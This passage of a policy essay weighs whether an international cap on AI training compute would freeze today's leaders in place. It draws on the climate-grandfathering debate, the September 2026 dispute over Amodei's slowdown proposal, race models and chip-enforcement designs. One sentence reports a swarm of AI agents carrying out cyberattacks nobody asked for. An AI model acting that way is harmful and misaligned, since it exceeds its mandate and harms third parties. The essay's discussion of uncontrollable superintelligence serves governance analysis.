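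Licensing could easily entrench today's leaders. Suppose approval for a training run of any size costs $150,000 in paperwork and inspections. At October 2026 rental prices, that is ten times the computing cost of a run at MIRI's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the cost at 10²⁴, and a hundredth of one percent at 10²⁷. The charge would therefore raise costs proportionally far more for a newcomer that needs many small runs than for a leader.

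Unfairness between firms probably matters less than unfairness between states. If a start-up never catches up, its investors lose money and its customers buy from someone else, perhaps at a higher price. A state that never catches up may have to rely on foreign companies for the AI its hospitals and army use, and it cannot move to a leading country as a start-up can.

### How philosophers argued about emission rights

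Climate negotiators faced the same moral question when they had to divide the right to emit greenhouse gases. In that debate, grandfathering means letting those who emitted more in the past emit more in the future. Governments have often accepted some grandfathering. For example, the European Union's carbon market at first required governments to give emitting businesses at least 95 percent of their permits for free (Knight 2012, *What is grandfathering?*).

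Philosophers mostly thought grandfathering unjust. Simon Caney defined it as the view that an actor's fair share of emissions depends on its past share, and that the actor should get these emission rights for free. He objected that if the whole world applied it, poor countries could not develop enough to meet their people's basic needs. He also said he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended it.

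Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, then offered a qualified defence. He starts from John Locke's account of how people come to own land. At first the land is a commons that nobody farms, and then some people fence off plots and work them. They may do this if they take no more than they can put to good use and leave "enough and as good" for others, so that nobody ends up worse off. When further fencing would harm someone, the commons closes. Some people then own large plots, some own small ones and some own nothing, but on this view the process was fair.

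Bovens applies the same reasoning to the atmosphere. The first steam engines used a little of its capacity to absorb gases and harmed nobody. He argues that once that capacity ran short, the commons should have closed, and existing users had a claim based on what they already used. To the objection that nobody can fence off the air, Bovens replies with the example of a fishing lake. Anyone can launch another boat there, but the authorities can protect past investment with catch quotas rather than by dividing the lake into plots.

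Bovens admits that the bare argument from past use is close to laughable, and he limits it heavily. Mevis (2011), in *Harvesting the flow, without dipping into the stock*, reports a lecture in which Bovens stressed that past use justifies a claim only as long as nobody is harmed. Knight explains that Bovens applies the "enough and as good" condition at all times, not just at first use. Many of today's emissions fail it because they leave too little for countries that never emitted much. Equality and welfare also count, so past use is only a starting point for dividing emission rights.

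Knight rejects even that. The first users were free to claim a share, but people born later find nothing left to claim, and they did nothing to earn whatever they inherit. Knight also doubts that emitting carbon could earn anyone a right. Knight does accept a practical defence, which is that people in high-emitting countries have built their lives around cars and plentiful electricity, so a given cut may hurt them more. That is one reason to allow them more, to weigh against other people's basic needs and each country's ability to pay.

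Negotiators often accept grandfathering because the largest emitters will not sign otherwise. Bovens compares this with conceding to the Mafia, which may prevent a bloodbath but does not make the terms fair.

### What carries over to training compute

The climate debate was about dividing a shared total, so each tonne one country emits leaves one tonne less for everyone else. A training run does not use up anyone else's allowance, so a cap can set the same limit for every developer. A uniform cap on new runs therefore does not grandfather anyone, and Caney's objection does not apply to it.

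One could argue that the shared total is the amount of danger the world will tolerate. Suppose each run above some size had a one percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten such runs would carry a risk of nearly 10 percent, and fifty a risk of nearly 40 percent. If the world accepted 10 percent and the leaders had already done ten runs, latecomers would get none. But carbon dioxide stays in the air, whereas a run that ended safely adds nothing to future risk, at least if the danger lay in the run itself. A follower's first large run would then add about as much risk as a leader's next one, which is a reason to limit both equally. If the danger comes from using a model, though, every exempt model adds to the total for as long as it is in use, and the comparison with emissions is much closer.

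Exempt models do bring grandfathering back. Locke's argument suits them better than it suits emissions, because owners make models deliberately, while greenhouse gas is a by-product. However, developers made their models partly from text that other people wrote. While training was unrestricted, the leaders left others free to train similar models, but a cap that forbids anyone to train an equally large one ends that freedom. If Locke's condition that "enough and as good" be left for others applies all the time, the owner's claim to exclusive use weakens unless others get something of similar value. Renting out the model on fair terms might provide that.

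Knight's practical defence is that hospitals and companies that rely on an exempt model would suffer if inspectors shut it down. That is a good reason to keep the model running, but not to reserve its benefits for one company.

Any start date for the exemption will be somewhat arbitrary. Knight makes this point about base years for emissions, arguing that nothing morally important separates what happened 364 days ago from what happened 365 days ago. A follower whose large run ended a week after the cap began would have a real grievance. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental rules, finds that grandfathering also removes the incentive to cut back before a regulation arrives. An AI company that held back out of caution would own a smaller exempt model than a rival that rushed. However, the review finds that grandfathering is sometimes the only possible mechanism, which may be true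 here if leaders refuse to give up their models.

Whether the privilege lasts depends mostly on research. As methods improve, new models built under a low ceiling would eventually match the exempted older ones, and the exemption would be worth little. Knight notes that most defenders treat grandfathering as a transition to something fairer. An effective ban on research would make the privilege permanent instead.

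### Replies to the objection, and their limits

A ceiling near the frontier constrains the leaders years before it affects anyone else. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, which suggests they don't expect the plan to protect that lead. However, a ceiling limits only the leaders' next models, not their existing ones or their other uses of compute.

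The best reply is that a follower would fall further behind without a cap. Suppose a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's training compute and a flat budget, and a dollar buys 49 percent more computation each year. If the leader's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the ratio between them rises from 10 to about 380 in three years. If a cap holds the leader at its starting level, the ratio falls to about 3 over the same period.

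That comparison slightly overstates how much a cap would help latecomers. It assumes that the leader's spending per run grows 38-fold in those three years, which may not happen. Gundlach and colleagues also expect the gap in quality to shrink eventually, even if the gap in compute keeps growing. A latecomer that can raise its spending faster than the leaders, as xAI did, has a better chance of catching up without the cap.

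The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence that escapes human control, which would threaten people in Malawi as much as people in California, so a country could gain from the cap without ever training a large model. But equal danger does not make the burden fair, because the leaders created most of the danger and have already earned money and influence from large models. In climate talks, many people argue that the countries that caused the problem should accept lower limits than the rest. Doing the same for AI would mean a higher ceiling for latecomers, which would bring back the danger, so the leaders would have to compensate them in some other way.

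Finally, most countries will never train a frontier model, so access to good models may matter more to them than the right to train. But a model's owner or its government can withdraw access, as Tahir warned. Chhabra (2025), testifying to American senators for Anthropic, said that the company barred users in China and companies anywhere with majority Chinese ownership. Under that rule, a hospital software firm in Kenya could lose access to its model if a Chinese company bought the firm. A country able to train a decent model of its own could use that model if it lost access to foreign ones, and can probably get better terms from foreign suppliers.

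### The dispute of September 2026

Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with him.

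He also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and remote access to data centres. He wrote that together these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

Chinese critics focused on this combination. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the newspaper also called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a policy institute,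 asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also kept frontier compute from China.

On 9 September, China's commerce ministry also accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was answering American accusations about distillation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the statement as a reply to the essay, but the essay came out three days after the ministry spoke. The ministry also accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly", and it would probably say the same of a compute cap that left the chip controls in place.

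President Xi Jinping told the BRICS summit of emerging economies in New Delhi on 13 September that "international rules must be written by all countries". He offered to set up an open-source AI community for the group, with training courses and help in developing language models. The offer is the first of five proposals in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026). It puts China on the side of the latecomers, and China gives up little by making it because Chinese companies already publish most of the best open-weight models. Stan (2026) reports in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS* that Beijing was meanwhile considering curbs on its own models, so this help might not last either, although nobody could recall models already published.

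President Trump rejected a slowdown the same day. He accepted some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). A day later he called the efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because of China.

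Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by being first to superintelligence or by supplying the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. The plan calls for tests before release and for an owner who can withdraw a model that misbehaves, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. On this argument, American open models would suffer while developing countries built on Chinese ones. Leavy cites three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same model many times.

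Beijing's complaint depends on chip controls continuing and working, while Leavy's depends on Chinese companies carrying on as Americans slow down. A cap that also bound China would largely answer Leavy, and ending the chip controls would answer much of Beijing's complaint. But doing both would shrink the American lead, which Amodei wants to keep. The charge of freezing the leaders in place is therefore stronger against his package than against a uniform cap. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that Amodei conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify.

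### What poorer countries ask for

Washington and Beijing dominated the September argument, but other governments have their own demands. India used its AI summit in Delhi to propose a path between the two, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). In July a representative of Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said that the next divide would be about "access to the capacity to shape technology". Renting a model from abroad would not meet the demand for that capacity.

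Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, explains why so many of these states prefer the United Nations. Most other AI groupings choose their own members, including the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads and which began in July with 29 members, and Pax Silica, an American-led effort on the AI supply chain. States with nothing to trade have no standing in such groups, and those that get in may receive chips and standards on terms they cannot influence. Schoemaker wants the UN to assess all these arrangements together in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology. Schoemaker also wants the UN to help pay for delegations that lack the money or expertise to take part.

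UN officials have proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI. Split equally among a hundred countries, it would give each $30 million. That would pay the 50-person team from the earlier cost example for two years, with nothing left for compute, or rent about 1,250 H100s for one year. It would help a country use and adapt models, but it would not pay for a training run anywhere near the higher ceilings.

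Some governments worry that rules will arrive before they have an industry to regulate. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, as saying that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first need a chance to take part. He was speaking at a Shanghai conference where China was courting developing countries, and he was not discussing a compute cap. The approval rules in MIRI's draft, which start at runs that cost about $15,000, would probably affect a country at Mongolia's stage long before it reached the ceiling.

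These demands are for chips, skills and a share in writing the rules, not for a right to train models of unlimited size. In principle, a cap could accommodate all of them.

### Who would run the cap

The MIRI draft starts with a council of the United States and China, each with a veto over large runs and over lasting changes to the ceiling. The practical case for this is that the two countries have received most of the world's AI compute, so no cap would work without them. As rivals, they would also have good reason to watch each other closely.

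The two founders' interests conflict much less over how to treat other countries. Both have companies with strong existing models, so both would gain from a generous exemption, and neither would gain much from helping a third country catch up. As long as only those two sat on the council, India would have no vote on the ceiling, the list of approved techniques or the cut-off date it had to follow. Because each founder could block changes, the original terms would usually stay in force, including any that favoured the founders.

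Amodei's plan has a similar weakness. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate first, and the wider negotiation would follow. A democracy without a frontier company would have little say in the standards that others later asked it to accept.

Xi's formula, in which all countries write the rules and act by consensus, has the opposite problem, because any state could block a decision, as India blocked the test-ban treaty in Geneva. A regulator that needed to lower the ceiling quickly after a breakthrough could not wait for everyone to agree. One compromise would leave emergencies and inspections to the two largest powers and give all members a vote on the height of the ceiling, the exemptions and the list of approved techniques. Those decisions affect latecomers most, and most of them leave time for a longer negotiation.

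If leaders draft such terms on their own, others may reject them whatever their merits. At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, someone leaked a text that Denmark had prepared with other rich countries. According to Bovens, developing countries calculated that under this text their emissions per person in 2050 would be about half those of rich countries. The leak caused an outcry, and the final accord set no specific national targets.

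## Letting others catch up versus limiting the spread of powerful AI

The governments that ask for chips, skills and a say in the rules do so partly so they can train models as large as a cap allows. The same chips and skills would let them train larger ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at half speed reaches MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, and if nobody stopped it, it would reach 10²⁵ in under eight months. Anything that helps a follower catch up therefore increases the number of actors that could build the AI the cap is meant to contain.

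The compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling, so letting others catch up is likely to conflict more with limiting the spread of powerful AI. Some models below the ceiling will probably be dangerous eventually, and some runs above it will probably become hard to stop. More actors could then misuse powerful AI, the race after the cap ends could be closer, and violations could be harder to find.

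### Misuse by more actors

Scher and colleagues fear, among other harms, cyberattacks and new biological weapons made with AI's help. Defenders would have AI too, but they may need time to use it. Even if defenders can eventually secure every important computer system, attackers may get capable models before that work is done.

Misuse depends more on who holds a model's parameters than on who trained it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, but it loses that control once it publishes the parameters. Only one developer has to publish a model's parameters for everyone to have access to it. Additional developers increase the risk of misuse mainly because any of them might publish a dangerous model or have one stolen.

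*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this to the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several actors can take a risky step alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for all. Suppose that publishing a certain model would be a disaster, and that each developer able to build it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 41 percent with five developers and 88 percent with 20. Real developers read the same research and would share some mistakes, so the chance would probably rise more slowly.

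### A closer race when the cap ends

When a cap ends, developers whose training runs have been the same size for years would start racing again from nearly equal positions. The best-known model of such a race is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016).

In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability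 matters more to winning than skimping on safety does.

Every team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others do. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a chance of 1/n of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. The cut also costs it ε/n, the extra risk of disaster if it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

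s = μ ÷ (en)

As long as this is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves everyone's precautions.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to watch the runner-up. Call its lead in capability Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader lowers its own safety until that gamble no longer pays for the runner-up, which happens at

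s = Δ ÷ e

At e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. One that is ahead by only 0.1 chooses 0.1, and its AI causes a disaster nine times out of ten. A compute cap helps followers by shrinking the lead, Δ, so in this model it would also make a disaster more likely.

The table shows values calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 2, where the largest possible difference in skill gives twice the advantage of dropping every precaution.

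| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, and so does more enmity. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first among many. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

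In this model, races are always safest when no one knows who can do what, which is an argument against inspections that reveal it. Later work is less pessimistic about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much better chance of victory. But they also point out that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in speed, and that a state that learns it is far behind may give up. Inspections under a cap could reassure the first state. They would matter less for the second, since a cap that let followers catch up would leave few of them far behind.

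The model makes strong assumptions. It has a single winner whose AI settles everything, which leaves out the possibility that several developers build dangerous systems within months of each other. It also assumes that all teams dislike each other equally, that they choose their precautions only once, and that nobody can make or enforce an agreement. It treats each precaution as a loss of speed, although customers may prefer a safer product. The exact percentages mean little, but a small lead still encourages poor safety whenever the prize is worth rushing for and a rival is close enough to take it.

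*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes one of these assumptions by letting states consider a catastrophe worse than a rival's victory. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Near parity, both race unless they think losing control would be very bad. When the gap is wide, the leader may pause while the laggard races for a small chance of overtaking it. If both consider losing control bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. A narrower gap therefore removes the danger of a desperate laggard but creates the danger that both states race. The outcome may depend more on what governments believe about the risk than on how far apart they are. The model has only two states, though, and if a cap let in ten more, all of them would need to believe that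 losing control is bad enough to justify pausing.

### Harder enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs for inspectors: stopping declared facilities from breaking the rules, keeping newly made chips from leaving the controlled system, and finding undeclared computing capacity. As the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for undeclared facilities fails first, because a small facility looks much like any other building and there are far more small buildings to check.

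The other two jobs, monitoring declared chips and controlling the supply of new ones, are more feasible. Inspectors can monitor each declared chip individually, and only a few companies make advanced chips. If control over new chips worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten looked only at technical feasibility, and disputes over law and sovereignty may cause problems before technical limits do.

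That finding makes the timing of catch-up important. Inspectors may have to track down every advanced chip sold to a follower before the agreement, whereas chips sold later through a controlled supply chain come with a record of where they are. Followers that want their own hardware would therefore be easier to accommodate under a working agreement than in the rush before one.

Detection helps only if there is time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might break out of their agreement quickly because AI chips would still exist. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the chips and factories if the world dismantled them. Followers that want to scale up as fast as the leaders as soon as the cap ends are asking for the same capacity that makes a breakout quick.

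Gan puts numbers on this for two rivals that have both paused. If one secretly resumes, the other has a limited time to notice and restart. The monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to that time, and in Gan's example it works out as

findings needed per month = 0.383 ÷ months available to respond

In this example, a follower six months behind with much less compute would need 12 months to catch a paused leader, so deterrence requires monitoring that produces 0.032 findings a month. With the leader's compute, the same follower would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterrence would require 0.087 findings a month. Neither country would pay for more than 0.056, because beyond that point monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. They would therefore make the agreement if the follower had much less compute, but not if it had as much as the leader, unless monitoring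 cost half as much.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and modelled a complete pause, which is stricter than a cap on training, but the direction of the result plausibly holds for a cap too. A cap that helps followers catch up needs inspection to become cheaper and faster each year, while one that keeps them far behind needs less improvement.

### The case against keeping AI in few hands

The obvious way to limit spread is to deny chips to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, add sanctions and visa bans if needed, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips. Only the MIRI draft restricts cloud access for non-members, so under the others a state that could not buy chips might still rent them.

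Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes controlling the chip supply as easy. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would tell the few companies that design and make chips to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and would bargain over access, exemptions and security guarantees.

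Friedman's argument is stronger. According to Belfield, the companies at the chokepoints of the supply chain are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Several of those places are late entrants in training frontier models, so the main tool for keeping late entrants out works only while some of them agree to use it.

States that gain from a cap also have reasons to help enforce it. Belfield expects that governments with their own AI rules would not tolerate a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by having no rules. An unsafe model trained there would harm them, and they would lose business to the haven. A state that gains nothing from the cap lacks these reasons and may smuggle chips, build its own or look for methods that need little compute. Belfield lists all three among the likely side effects of chip controls.

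Concentration also has dangers. Scher and colleagues argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. They use this as an argument for stopping superintelligence altogether, and they admit that tracking chips and researchers could also serve authoritarian governments. Short of superintelligence, the risk is dependence. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, say that states without frontier models must either adopt foreign systems, whose owners may copy their data or cut them off, or avoid those systems and fall behind.

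These arguments don't remove the danger of misuse by many actors, but they do affect how the two options compare. Keeping AI among two states and a handful of companies reduces the number of places where something can go wrong, but it also leaves fewer people able to object when something does.

### Designs that try to serve both aims

Negotiators could give followers several things short of an unrestricted right to build. They differ in how much dangerous capacity goes with the benefit.

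| Design | What followers get | What spreads | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models without their parameters | Good models immediately | Use, and some ability through distillation | The owner or its government withdraws access |
| Shared income | Money for staff, data and public services | Little, unless it buys chips | The leader stops paying |
| Shared computing capacity | Chips to run and adapt models | Skills and some research capacity | The host or the owner shuts the site |
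| A later or higher allowance | A chance to train what leaders already have | The capability that the cap restricts | Other states demand the same exemption |
| Chips in return for inspection | Hardware at home | The means to break the cap | The state expels inspectors and keeps the chips |
| A joint project | A share of a frontier model and of decisions about it | Methods, among all the partners | Disputes over money, secrecy and control |

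Giving followers access to models without sharing the parameters spreads powerful AI the least, and leaders can offer it immediately. Guaranteeing that access is the hard part, because a follower that cannot retaliate has little leverage over the supplier. Forethought, which studies how societies could handle advanced AI, suggests that middle powers invest in frontier companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access. Middle powers could also support American foreign policy, or build ties with China so that they have an alternative. The last option would involve threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which Forethought concedes is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. It would also undermine the controls that a cap depends on.

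Sharing income is safer than sharing technology, but harder to sustain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that wants a laggard to stay out of a dangerous race. Regular payments fail because the leader has no reason to continue once the laggard is too far behind to compete, and the laggard can foresee this. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing some technical discoveries can work, since it keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing stays credible. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states receive civilian technology in exchange for restraint.

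When the prize for winning is large, the deal that Stafford and Trager describe works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is far behind has nothing to bargain with, and one that is very close presumably thinks it has a good chance of winning. A cap would move followers through this range. Poor states with few chips may start too far behind to get a deal, and China may already be too close for one.

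Donors who give computing capacity as aid can monitor its use. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists economic growth, technological self-determination and the donors' own geopolitical interests among the reasons to help other states. If OpenAI set aside 1 percent of the chips it was using at the end of 2025, followers would have about 17,400 H100-equivalents, worth some $420 million a year at October 2026 rental prices. In monitored data centres, inspectors could check that followers used the chips to run and adapt models. Followers could later apply the experience they gained to their own projects, which would support their self-determination but is also part of the risk of sharing chips.

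A later or higher allowance does most to close the gap in quality, but it also spreads the powerful AI that the cap is meant to restrict. Letting followers train models only as large as those leaders already have in use could limit the harm, because each new model would give another state or firm a capability that already exists. This would still narrow the lead that, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, lets a leader take precautions without losing the race.

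The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback in its Plan A. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan would make research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up near the frontier, while inspections stop any state from turning a large cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. Gan's results suggest that stopping such projects gets harder as more countries and companies catch up. In Gan's example, an agreement lasts longer when monitoring is cheaper and when the two sides share a programme of safety research, which makes cooperation worth more to both.

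### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would allow sales of advanced chips only to states with adequate AI rules. A new international AI agency would check each state's rules, and a state that failed could try again later. The plan would be introduced in stages, starting with a serial number for every advanced chip and a registry that would need reports from only six companies. Audits of suppliers and security features on the chips would follow. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only at the last stage.

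Belfield recognises that critics may say this divides states unfairly, as they say of the nuclear treaty. Chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent losing supplies, and China could see the agreement as hostile. Belfield answers that American export controls already cut off China's supply, while this agreement would at least offer a way to regain it.

The threat to withhold chips is strong in a race because old chips soon fall behind, so nobody can stockpile a lasting advantage. The threat is weaker under a fixed cap. A state with 10,000 H100s can complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 23 days this year, and in any later year that the chips still work. Cutting off new supplies would limit how many people it could serve, but the state could still train at the cap or beyond it. To keep the threat strong, members would need a way to disable chips already delivered,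 or to keep them in facilities that the buyer does not fully control, and buyers who wanted independence would dislike either option.

### Joint projects

Merging teams is the only design here that helps followers and may also reduce the number of racers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend it as the most useful way to cut the number of teams. In their model, with μ = 2, e = 1 and everyone's capabilities known, a race between two leaders and twelve separate national projects has an 87 percent chance of ending in disaster. Merging the twelve into one lowers the chance to 53 percent, which is still higher than the 42 percent for the two leaders alone.

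The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues shows why middle powers might merge. It projects the costs of the largest training run and the largest computing cluster as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

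The projections assume that past growth continues, at 2.4-fold a year for runs and 1.9-fold for clusters. The blueprint concludes that no single middle power could pay for a frontier programme for long without something like a wartime economy.

The blueprint's figures for computing capacity in October 2025 are 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together. These totals come from a dataset of known clusters and must be far too low, since Epoch AI put OpenAI alone at about 1.74 million two months later. The proportions may be more useful. On these figures, the other G7 countries together have about a fourteenth of American capacity. The blueprint also gives the European Union 5 percent of the world's AI compute.

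A cap would make the blueprint's plan much easier to carry out. Europe plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised AI chips. Even if those chips only matched the H100 and ran at half speed, all five sites could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 46 days, and one alone could do so in under eight months. Without a cap, the sites would fall further behind as the largest runs grew. According to the blueprint, the chips would come mostly from American companies, so the US government could delay the project by blocking sales.

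The blueprint's case on talent is weaker. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure treats a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California as available to Canada. The conference data described earlier, which count researchers by where they work, put about 69 percent of top researchers in the United States and China.

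In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues cite the proportional contributions that members make to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as an example of how to share costs. They also suggest giving members that contribute more to the AI project wider rights to use its models. They leave open whether the project would license its models, run them centrally for members or publish them. That choice may be the hardest to settle because it decides how far capability spreads. They note that partners with different interests would find it harder to withhold technology from others. This is reassuring for an outsider that wants access, but for an inspector it means that several governments, each with staff who know the methods, would all have to keep the same secrets.

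Goldstein and Salib instead propose that the United States and China jointly back a single laboratory. This would end the most dangerous race, between the two states with the most chips. But a follower outside the project would have only one supplier, backed by both powers, and could no longer use one of them to get better terms from the other.
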